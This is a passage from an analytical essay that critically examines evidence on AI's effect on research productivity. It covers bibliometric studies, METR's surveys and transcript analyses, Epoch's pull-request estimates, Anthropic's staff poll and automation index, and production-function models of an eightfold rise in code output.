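Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) reply in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accept that the artefact is real but argue that it is too small to explain their result. They compare the detector with random flagging at the same rate, 14.7% of papers. The detector's coefficient is higher by 0.119, or about 13%.

Their other tests also find a positive association:

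- Authors with a flagged paper in 2023 posted 17.3% more preprints in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. Applied to data from before ChatGPT, the same test shows a change of −0.9%. This comparison has no control group, so it includes any growth that affected everybody between 2022 and 2024.
- Adding authors who adopted later to the control group gives a rise of about 7%. The same artefact affects these authors, so it largely cancels out.
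- Authors whose papers showed more signs of AI use in one quarter posted more papers in the next.

The published numbers allow a rough estimate of the artefact's size. In Renault and colleagues' data, random flags on 10% and 20% of papers gave coefficients of 0.16 and 0.31, so a rate of 14.7% would give about 0.23, nearly two thirds of the replicated estimate of 0.36. Kusumegi and colleagues object that random flags also pick out people whose output really rose, because those people have more papers to flag. The formula, which leaves out any real rise, gives 0.16, a little under half of the replicated estimate. Random flags at the same 14.7% rate on data from before ChatGPT would be a better benchmark.

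An association of around 10% therefore seems more defensible than 36%, but even that may not be an effect of AI. Researchers may turn to a language model when they have several papers to write up, and none of these tests accounts for that. Kusumegi and colleagues say they do not claim a causal effect.

### A second design, with matched controls

In *Can GenAI Improve Academic Performance?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) study journal articles in the social and behavioural sciences from 2021 to 2024. They use ChatGPT's release as the starting date for everyone, instead of dating adoption by a first paper.

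| | Kusumegi and colleagues | Filimonovic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Preprints a month | Journal articles a year |
| Sign of AI use | One abstract above the threshold | Larger share of AI-associated words after 2022 than before |
| Adoption date | First flagged paper | Release of ChatGPT |
| Comparison group | Authors without a flagged paper | Three matched non-users for each user |
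| Estimated rise | 36% to 60% | 15% in 2023, 36% in 2024 |

Both studies control for permanent differences between researchers and for changes that affect everybody. Filimonovic and colleagues also match users with non-users on their publications in 2021 and 2022, journal impact, career length, gender, field and country. Neither study has data on new grants or larger teams, so both estimates could be biased if researchers tended to start using language models around the time they gained funding or staff.

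The matched design still has a selection problem, because people who publish more after 2022 have more chances to use one of the listed words. If each paper has a 10% chance of containing such a word, a researcher who had never used one before has a 19% chance of counting as a user after publishing two papers in 2023 and 2024, and a 47% chance after publishing six. Matching researchers on their output before 2023 doesn't remove this bias, because it comes from their output afterwards. Repeating the analysis with neutral words would show how large the bias is.

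The 15% rise in 2023 is also suspiciously early, because many journal articles published that year were probably finished before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022.

Random assignment would avoid these problems. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, randomly chose about half of 31,020 arXiv preprints and emailed their authors feedback written by a language model. Authors who were sent feedback posted 12.55% more revisions within a month than those who received none, but this was only 0.005 extra revisions per paper. Among those who had shown little sign of AI use, the average AI-detector score for later papers rose from 0.142 to 0.150.

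The email could in principle serve as an instrument for AI use, but it changed behaviour too little. If moving from a score of zero to one raised output by 30%, a difference of 0.008 would raise it by only 0.24%. The feedback might also have affected later papers directly.

### More papers or more research?

Even an unbiased estimate of how much language models increase the number of papers could overstate the gain in research. Suppose a researcher investigates ten ideas a year and writes up only the best four because each paper takes weeks to write. If a language model makes writing faster, she may write up six. Her paper count rises by 50%, although she still investigates ten ideas. She could also raise her count by splitting one project into two short papers or choosing easier questions that lead to a paper sooner.

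*The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. When AI mainly speeds up writing and analysis, researchers may publish a larger share of their investigations. They also spend less time improving results that are already good enough to publish. But if AI helps them identify the best projects early, they become more selective.

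*The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that US National Institutes of Health grants with more signs of AI use led to somewhat more papers, but mostly not to "hit" papers. It finds no detectable relationship among National Science Foundation grants. The data cover only the first year or two after each award.

Polished writing has also become a less reliable sign of quality. Kusumegi and colleagues scored abstracts for complexity, using sentence length and syllables per word. Greater complexity was associated with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers without signs of AI use, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers.

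The same reversal appeared in 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, but the differences were small. A 20-point increase in writing complexity went with a review score about 0.1 higher for unassisted papers and 0.06 lower for AI-assisted ones, on a scale from 1 to 10. Complex wording may now partly reflect how much of the text a model wrote, so the reversal doesn't show that using AI made anyone's research worse.

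In computer science, total paper counts reveal little about individual output. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, divide each paper equally among its authors, so that

$$\text{papers} = \text{authors} \times \text{average output per author}$$

Nearly all the growth in papers from 2010 to 2025 came from having more authors, and the same is true of AI papers. Average output per author barely changed, but this doesn't rule out an effect from AI. Authors who published in both 2021 and 2025 increased their output on average, while newcomers with few papers lowered the overall average. If language models helped some newcomers publish at all, comparing established authors before and after adoption would miss that contribution.

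*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study of 41 million natural science papers in which AI use was associated with more publications and citations, but narrower topics. The study did not cover research on AI methods.

These estimates have two further limits when applied to AI laboratories. The two studies of authors' output end in 2024 and mostly capture help with writing, not agents that write code and run experiments. Laboratories also keep some of their most valuable findings secret. A researcher may never publish a training method that saves her company millions of dollars, and a company that decides to publish less will appear less productive even if its research has sped up.

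### A result that outsiders couldn't check

In November 2024, a doctoral student at MIT posted a paper claiming that AI had greatly increased discoveries at a materials-science laboratory. The paper described a randomised rollout, which would have made it rare causal evidence of AI's effect on research itself. The press covered it widely, and Futurism's *More than just embarrassing* (2025) recounts that the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to it.

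Acemoglu and Autor later took concerns about the paper to MIT, which held a confidential review. In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. It did not disclose the outcome of the review, citing privacy law and its own policy.

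Random assignment removes selection bias only if the assignment took place and the data are real, and readers of the materials paper could not check either condition. Renault and colleagues could rebuild the analysis of arXiv preprints from public records, and they identified its main bias within five months of publication. Laboratories' internal figures on uplift are as hard to check as the materials paper was, so even honest mistakes in them could go unnoticed. A laboratory could let an outside evaluator examine the underlying records without making them public.

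## Judged time savings: surveys, transcripts and ratings by models

No AI laboratory appears to have published a trial of how much AI raises its own researchers' output. Many of the figures that exist come from studies with no comparison group, in which somebody judges what would have happened without AI. The judge may be the person who did the work or a language model that reads a record of it. Most of these studies calculate some version of

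$$\text{time savings factor} = \frac{\text{judged hours without AI}}{\text{hours spent with AI}}$$

If a researcher spends 5 hours using AI on tasks that would supposedly have taken her 20 hours without it, the estimated speedup factor is 4. The 5 hours can come from records, but someone has to judge how long the tasks would have taken without AI. If that judgment is 50% too high, the true factor is about 2.7.

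### Why judged savings are upper bounds

Even a judge who is right about the hours can overstate the gain. Suppose a researcher spends 1 hour having an agent build an interactive dashboard for her data, which would have taken her 10 hours by hand. She has saved 9 hours only if she would have built the dashboard without the agent. Otherwise she would have spent that hour on other work, and the gain is the difference in value between the dashboard and that work.

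The dashboard is worth less to her than 10 hours of her ordinary work, because she wouldn't have spent that long on it. It is presumably worth at least the 1 hour she chose to spend, so her gain is between zero and nine hours. If the dashboard is worth two hours of ordinary work, she has gained one hour. In a 40-hour week with no other AI use, the judged factor is then 49/40, or 1.23, while the true gain in value is 41/40, or 1.03.

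The bound holds only if the judge doesn't underestimate how long the work would take without AI, and if the researcher knows what her work is worth. It covers only the work the judge sees.

### Asking people: METR's survey

METR's survey of 349 technical workers, with its medians of 1.4 to 2 times for value and 3 times for speed, was an attempt to get round the dashboard problem. METR asked about value in three ways:

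- how many months a person would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's;
- how many copies of her, without AI, her team would have to hire to replace her;
- what fraction of the value she would have produced without AI.

Someone who answers two months to the first question should answer roughly one half to the third, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the two sets of answers. METR had also expected people to give a higher number for copies than for months, because splitting work between people makes it less efficient, but saw no clear sign of this. The answers to the different questions were moderately correlated, so people weren't answering at random, but their answers could still be wrong.

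A few tasks can produce most of the gap between speed and value. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of her week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Her average speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, although nine tenths of her work is no faster. METR found a smaller gap than it had expected.

METR's sample is a weak basis for claims about technical workers in general. METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, X, and its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. About 70% of participants were paid an average of $200. The sample included 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, but the headline medians combine them with engineers, founders and managers. Those medians therefore don't show whether AI helps less with research than with programming.

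Several signs suggest that the answers are too high. METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew how badly developers had misjudged AI's effect in the early-2025 trial. They may also have overreacted to that result, or their work may suit AI less. METR then examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public output for two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others and had too little information to judge another two. The seventh did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value.

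Respondents estimated their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The first figure is close to the speedup that developers in the early-2025 trial believed they were getting from AI when it was slowing them down. The survey's respondents did different work and may have been right about it, but the similarity is a reason for caution.

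METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. It considers this weak evidence, partly because an employer receives most of the value of an employee's extra output. One of its suggestions is to take away some people's access for a month with a known probability, so that the question is no longer hypothetical. If METR chose those people at random, it could also compare their output with everyone else's.

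### Asking a model: METR's transcripts

A transcript records what a person asked an agent to do and what the agent produced, so a judge doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory. METR studied 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated with Claude Code in January 2026. One OpenAI model shortened the transcripts, and another, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output without AI. METR told GPT-5 to leave out failed requests, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents.

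METR measured the time people spent by counting every ten-minute window in which a person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was directing several agents. This measure is rough because it misses long stretches of silent reading and counts ten minutes for a message that took ten seconds.

The best single estimates of each person's time savings range from 2.1 to 11.6 times. METR widened the range to about 1.5 to 13 times to allow for day-to-day variation. These figures cover only work done with Claude Code, so the last column below estimates a factor for a whole eight-hour day, assuming AI left the rest of the day unchanged.

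| Person | Factor on assisted work | Hours a day with Claude Code | Factor for an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 11.3 | – |
| B | 6.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| C | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| D | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| E | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| F | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| G | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Person A often had more than ten terminal sessions open and let agents run for hours while starting others. The median whole-day factor for the seven people is about 1.9. That figure still counts every dashboard as the hours it would have taken to make by hand.

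That overcounting can be large. One staff member looked back at eight pull requests and thought that three and a half of them, which made up 47% of the estimated unaided hours, would not have existed without AI. If 10 hours of assisted work had replaced 40 unaided hours, the factor would be 4. Treating 47% of those 40 hours as worthless would lower it to 2.1. The true factor is probably between 2.1 and 4, because the extra work was presumably worth something.

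METR checked the judge against 34 estimates by its staff. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the staff's, and the correlation between the logarithms of the two sets was 0.83. But nobody did the tasks without AI, so the check shows only that the judge's estimates roughly matched people's guesses. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so if the judge doubled all its estimates, the correlation would still be 0.83 but every savings factor would double. In most of the 34 cases, the judge's estimate was higher than the person's. When several staff estimated their own savings at the end of a day, all their answers were below the figure calculated from the transcripts.

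METR calls the factor a "soft" upper bound because it could be too low for someone who gains even more from AI in work that leaves no Claude Code transcript, such as a long conversation with a chatbot about an experiment. METR doubts that this applied to the seven people in the study.

### Days that hold more than 24 hours of work

Outsiders rarely have a laboratory's transcripts, but they can read the code it publishes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It identified 41 core contributors and asked three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, how long one experienced engineer would need to reproduce each of their merged pull requests without AI. Epoch took the median estimate and divided the hours equally between the days when the contributor made commits for that pull request.

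| Quarter | Contributor-days | Judged at 12 hours or more | Judged at 24 hours or more | 90% interval for 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, second (from April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% | 0.7–5.8% |
| 2025, third | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% | 0.3–1.8% |
| 2025, fourth | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% | 0.5–2.0% |
| 2026, first | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% | 4.1–6.5% |
| 2026, second (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% | 6.8–9.9% |

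Epoch's headline comparison is a rise from 2% to 8% over a year in the share of contributor-days that reached 24 hours. The 2% is based on only two days out of 101, so the second half of 2025 is a better starting point. About nine of 1,000 contributor-days reached 24 hours in that period, and about 69 of 844 did in the second quarter of 2026. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, but Epoch's intervals treat each day as independent, and a few people who began running many agents could account for much of it.

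Crossing the 24-hour threshold would prove AI uplift if the hours and dates were right, because no engineer can do that much unaided work in a day. But a contributor might write code by hand for four days and commit it all on the fifth, and Epoch's method would then assign perhaps 30 hours of work to that day. Epoch says it has no reliable data to check how it assigned the hours.

The three models ranked pull requests almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. When Epoch gave the judges more time to reason on 20 pull requests, the median estimate changed by about 10%. Adding file-reading tools and the full code made almost no further difference. These checks show that the method is stable but can't establish its accuracy. METR's comparison with human estimates doesn't apply here, because Epoch's judges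 saw the finished code instead of a transcript.

A constant error in the judges' estimates would change the percentages but could not cause the rise. Longer code could cause it, because the judges estimated the time needed to write exactly the code that was merged, and an engineer working by hand might have solved the same problem in half as many lines. If agents wrote a growing share of the code and used more lines than engineers would, the judged hours would rise faster than useful work. Epoch therefore treats its figures as an upper bound on time saved. Epoch also can't calculate an uplift factor from them, because it doesn't know how many hours the contributors worked.

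### Anthropic's fourfold figure

Anthropic's estimate of a fourfold gain comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people in its research teams, and is one of the few published figures specifically about AI researchers. The system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's document on the model's abilities and risks, reports that answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four. Anthropic later gave the median, also about four, and explained that staff had compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

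That wording should exclude projects that exist only because of AI, but it doesn't clearly exclude extra tasks within a project, such as the dashboard. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about these distinctions.

Redwood Research complained in a post that the system card didn't give the question or say how long people had spent answering it. "Four times as productive" could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. It could also mean that the company would do equally well without AI if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, which is a much stronger claim. The post's author estimated, with low confidence, that the gain in the second sense was about 1.55 times. This estimate is also a judgement without a comparison group, so it can't settle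 how large the gain is, but some of the gap between the two numbers may come from different definitions rather than different beliefs.

Anthropic had already seen staff revise such answers. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic suspected this number would fall once it had clarified the question in conversation, as similar numbers had for the previous model. It also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

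METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had cited in its February 2026 risk report, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR's objections included the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. The later poll had 130 respondents, which addresses the objection about sample size but not the one about calibration.

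### The share of work that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, rates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does, on a scale devised by Epoch AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it needs no human involvement. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

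These percentages describe who does the work, and they are compatible with almost any effect on output. Suppose that Claude leads tasks that used to take up 26% of researchers' time:

| Time people now spend on the 26% | Time people now spend on the other 74% | Uplift on the old work |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Same as before | 1.0 |
| One tenth | Same as before | 1.3 |
| One tenth | Half | 2.5 |
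| One tenth | One fifth | 5.7 |

In the first row, checking Claude's work takes as long as doing it. Most of the difference between the other rows comes from work that Claude doesn't lead.

The share of tasks that Claude leads can also rise because people add tasks. If a laboratory has 100 tasks and Claude leads one, the share is 1%. If the laboratory adds 34 minor tasks that nobody would have done by hand, and Claude leads them all, the share becomes 35/134, or 26%, although the original work hasn't changed. The rise may also look sudden, because a modest improvement in the model could move many tasks that were just below the level 4 threshold across it.

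Anthropic doesn't treat the index as a speed-up. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much they involved AI, and a separate Claude model rated the level of AI involvement.

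A second Claude helps catch careless mistakes, but both models may miss the same things. They might accept an agent's confident summary of its own work and miss the hour a researcher spent correcting that work in an unrecorded conversation. The ratings could instead understate AI's role if Claude is strict about what counts as leading. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how capable Claude appears, and outsiders can't repeat the exercise without the company's records. Anthropic could have people rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's answers, and have another company's model rate the same evidence. It should also keep the rating model fixed, because a new rater could change the index even if the work stayed the same.

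Outside checks may become possible. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own employees.

### The case for judged estimates

Despite these problems, judged estimates are often the only ones available for current tools, and a well-designed poll is much better than nothing. The main Copilot experiments took place in 2022 and 2023, and METR's second trial lost many of the people and tasks that mattered most. A laboratory can poll its researchers about a new model within weeks, before the public has access to it, and nobody has to work without AI. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

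METR recommends that laboratories define the question carefully, ask about value, and prioritize surveying managers or people who study productivity over the staff doing the work. Managers see which results a project needed, so they may be less impressed by a dashboard it didn't need. But they have their own reasons to think that an expensive tool is worth the money.

Judged estimates are better evidence of how the gain changes than of how large it is, provided the question and the judge stay the same. If everybody overstates their gain by 30% each year, the estimated growth from one year to the next is still correct. The rise from 1.3 to 2 in METR's survey doesn't meet this condition, because people estimated both figures in 2026 and had to remember the first. The error is also likely to change over time. As AI speeds up more kinds of work, people will do more things they would never have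 done by hand, and judged savings will probably grow faster than the value of the output.

A randomised trial could test the judges' estimates, as METR suggests for its transcript method. In METR's later pilot on a fixed research task, people with Fable 5 progressed 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. A model could estimate the time savings from both groups' transcripts without knowing who had which tool. If its estimates implied that people with Fable 5 were four times as fast, METR would know roughly how much to reduce such estimates for that kind of task.

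## From lines of code to research output: Anthropic's eightfold increase

A count of merged code doesn't depend on anyone's guess about what they would have done without AI. But code is only one input to research, so estimating research output from the count requires a model of how code contributes to results. Kwa, who works at METR but is giving his own view, builds several such models in a July 2026 note. He concludes that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times.

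### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic counts lines of code merged per engineer per day. The figure stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. It reached 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

Anthropic's report compares current output with a 2021–2025 baseline in its introduction and a 2024 baseline in its main text. Kwa uses 2021–2024, which should give nearly the same multiple as 2024 alone because output was flat over those years. Including 2025, when output was already rising, would raise the baseline and lower the multiple.

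The report also attributes the eightfold rise to "the typical engineer", but Kwa explains that the figure is a mean. Anthropic divides all merged code by the number of people who wrote any of it in the previous twelve months. Suppose ten engineers each merged 100 lines a day before AI. If nine of them now merge 300 and the tenth merges 5,300, the mean has risen eightfold, but the typical engineer's output has only tripled. Use of coding tools can be about this uneven. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that the median Cursor user generates about 700 lines a week with it, while a user at the 90th percentile generates almost 9,000.

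Merged code is also a poor match for research code. It includes work on Anthropic's products, and it probably leaves out many scripts that researchers write for a single experiment.

Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. DeLong, in *Programmer "Productivity"*, makes the same objection with an old and possibly apocryphal story in which IBM claimed to have contributed more than Microsoft to their joint projects because its teams had written more lines. Willison, a programmer, defends line counts on his blog. Engineers used to produce 50 or 60 lines of production-ready code on most days, so he thinks a thousand a day would be a real improvement if the code were equally well tested and easy to maintain.

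Other counts have risen less. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* reported that engineers were merging 67% more pull requests a day as more of them used Claude Code. If this figure covers the same people and period as the 2.5-fold rise in lines, the average pull request grew by about half. That could mean engineers were making bigger changes or writing longer code for the same changes.

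### A simple model of research

Kwa divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and communicating. His simplest model is a Cobb-Douglas production function, the same kind that METR used in its example of documents and pull requests:

$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here *Y* is research output, *q_n* is the amount of code, *q_o* is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI multiplies the amount of code by *M* and leaves other work unchanged, research output rises by a factor of

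$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} = 2.83$$

This is researcher uplift, and turning it into an overall speed-up is a separate step.

The 0.5 is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. The uplift would be 1.68 if researchers spent a quarter of their time coding and 4.76 if they spent three quarters. It would be below two for any share under one third.

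The model also assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

### Why the elasticity of substitution hardly changes the answer

The Cobb-Douglas function fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at one. Nobody knows the true value for AI research, so Kwa also uses a more general function, in which the elasticity σ can vary:

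$$Y = \left[\beta\, q_n^{\rho} + (1-\beta)\, q_o^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Both quantities are now multiples of their levels before AI. Extra code is of little use without more of the other work when σ is low, but it can largely replace that work when σ is high.

Write *g* for the factor by which AI raises the amount of code a researcher produces per hour of coding. If researchers always divide their time to get the most research done, then

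$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

Anthropic's figure supplies *M*. For each value of σ, the two equations then give *g* and *U*:

| Elasticity σ | Code per hour | Share of time spent coding | Other work | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 1.66 times | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 times | 50% | Unchanged | 2.83 |
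| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 0.34 times | 2.91 |

In the first row, researchers soon have all the code they can use, so they move their time to other work and get 66% more of it done. With few hours left for coding, they could produce eight times as much code only if AI made them extremely fast at it. In the last row, extra code stays valuable, so researchers spend most of their time on it and need a much smaller speed-up to reach eightfold output, but they give up two thirds of their other work. The uplift is nearly the same in both cases.

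The near-equality is partly a coincidence, as METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* also explains. Moving the elasticity from 1 to a nearby value σ changes the logarithm of the uplift by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta\,(1-\beta)\,(\sigma-1)\,(\ln M-2)\,\ln M$$

The factor (ln *M* − 2) is zero when *M* is *e*², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. If Anthropic's code output reached 20 times its old level, the same range of elasticities would give an uplift of 3.4 to 6.0.

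Kwa argues that the amount of code is still better evidence than the speed of coding, because it reflects how researchers respond to faster coding. If he knew only that AI made coding eight times as fast per hour, elasticities from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 2.2 to 4.5.

### The assumption about researchers' time

The narrow range depends on the assumption that researchers divide their time well. The middle column of the table below is based on that assumption. In the last column, researchers produce eight times as much code but still spend half their time coding, whatever the elasticity, so their other work stays the same.

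| Elasticity σ | Uplift if researchers divide their time optimally | Uplift if half their time still goes on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.47 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 3.66 |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, most of the benefit comes from the hours AI frees for that other work. If researchers spend those hours generating more code instead, the benefit largely disappears.

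Kwa uses the same assumption to rule out low elasticities. At σ = 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast and take only 3.5% of researchers' time, which he finds implausible. He thinks coding is less than 23 times as fast and takes more than 17% of their time, so σ must be at least 0.5.

Someone could instead accept the same facts and reject the assumption that Anthropic's staff use their time optimally. An elasticity of 0.25 best fitted Demirer and colleagues' data on software projects. If staff used their time optimally, that elasticity would imply that coding was about 270 times as fast and took up less than 2% of the working day. So either code substitutes for other work more easily at Anthropic than in those projects, or Anthropic's staff write more code than is best for research. Kwa's estimate requires the first explanation. Demirer and colleagues' figure is weak evidence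 for the second, because it comes from a different production process and fits their data only loosely. The count of lines is not evidence for either explanation over the other.

Kwa mentions convenience, company policy and the fun of working with agents as reasons people might write too much code. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason but not the others. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when a firm doesn't minimise its costs, its budget reflects what it believes each input contributes, which may differ from what the input actually contributes. Researchers' timesheets would likewise reflect what they believe about the value of code.

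### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

AI probably speeds up writing a plotting script more than writing the code for a large experiment, and a line of the plotting script is usually worth less. Kwa therefore builds a version with two kinds of code, low-stakes and high-stakes. He assumes that the two are hard to substitute for each other (an elasticity of 0.5) and that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. In this version, coding as a whole still takes half of researchers' time.

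| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speed-up, low-stakes | Speed-up, high-stakes | Kwa's uplift | Uplift with matching weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 | 2.76 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 | 2.62 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 | 2.40 |

Kwa considers shares outside this range implausible, so he estimates an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66. The estimate also depends on the assumed elasticity between the two kinds of code. Varying the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 moves the estimate by about 11% when the low-stakes share is 90%, and by about 17% when the share is 30%.

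Kwa notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did. One step looks inconsistent. As the low-stakes share approaches 100%, nearly all code gets the same speed-up, so the estimate should return to 2.83, but in his results it moves away. His formula for dividing coding time treats the pre-AI division as optimal, but his formula for the value of code uses weights that would make a different division optimal, except when the share is 50%. The last column uses weights that make the pre-AI division optimal. The range becomes 2.40 to 2.76, which slightly supports his conclusion, but a larger share of low-stakes code now goes with a higher uplift, the reverse of his original pattern.

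### Wordier code

All these estimates treat a line written in 2026 as equivalent to a line written in 2024. If AI uses more lines to do the same job, *M* is too high.

METR's early-2025 trial provides some evidence because it randomly assigned which tasks allowed AI. Among the ten developers who completed both kinds of task, pull requests had 1.22 to 2.57 times as many added lines when AI was allowed (95% interval). Kwa uses 1.83 as a central estimate and calls it sketchy. The sample is tiny, the models are old, and some of the extra lines may have been useful.

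Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 to correct for wordiness leaves 4.4 times as much code. The simple model then gives an uplift of 2.09. The version with two kinds of code gives 1.84 to 2.08, or 1.92 to 2.06 with matching weights. At the ends of METR's interval, the simple model gives 2.56 and 1.76. Wordiness alone could therefore bring the uplift below two, though not far.

Kwa doubts that the wordiness factor is much above two, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output stood at 2.5 times its old level, and he has heard that later models are not much wordier. Even if the entire rise to 2.5 were wordiness, code output would still have grown 3.2-fold since then, which implies an uplift of 1.79. However, people may stop reading code once agents produce so much of it, and then nobody would trim it. Kwa accepts that very fast coding could bloat code further.

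### Code of little use

Code can also do something new without advancing research. At METR, Kwa has seen staff generate a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. In a more valuable example from Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years. The fixes presumably helped customers, but it is much less clear that they helped AI research.

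Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* warns against converting the share of code that AI writes into a speed-up for engineers, although it says the number of merged lines written by AI has some predictive value. AI makes low-value code especially easy to produce, so both measures can rise quickly while research output barely increases.

Kwa's general function already accounts for some of this, because each additional piece of code adds less value than the last. He also puts a lower bound on the code's value. If a researcher chooses to do a task that AI makes 25 times as fast, and she judges the value of her time correctly, each hour the task would have taken by hand is worth at least 4% of an ordinary hour of her work.

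Nate Rush, who co-led METR's early-2025 trial, agrees that a twofold uplift for a single researcher is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. In a comment that Kwa reproduces, Rush suggests that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy, and that code of very low value might inflate the volume by roughly another factor of two. He puts the increase in real code at closer to 2.5 times. Under the simple model, that would be an uplift of 1.58. Neither factor is extreme, and nobody outside Anthropic can rule them out.

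### Who is in the average

A change in who contributes can move the average even if nobody's output changes. Suppose 100 engineers each merge 100 lines a day and 100 occasional contributors each merge 10, for an average of 55. If the occasional contributors stop, the average rises 82%, to 100. Kwa thinks a change on this scale is unlikely at Anthropic. If sales staff began submitting small changes with Claude's help, that could also have lowered the average, and eightfold would then understate the increase.

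Navigara (2026) scores commits by their complexity and purpose. Its measure of output per engineer rose 116% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, but 98% among 418 engineers who were active throughout. If changes in which engineers were active inflated Anthropic's figure by a similar proportion, the eightfold rise would fall to about 7.3-fold and the uplift from 2.83 to 2.71.

Uneven gains matter more, because Kwa's formula rises less than proportionally with the amount of code, so applying it to an average overstates the average uplift. The uplift is 1.73 for each of the nine engineers who tripled their output and 7.28 for the one who multiplied hers by 53. The average across all ten is 2.29, while applying the formula to the average amount of code gives 2.83.

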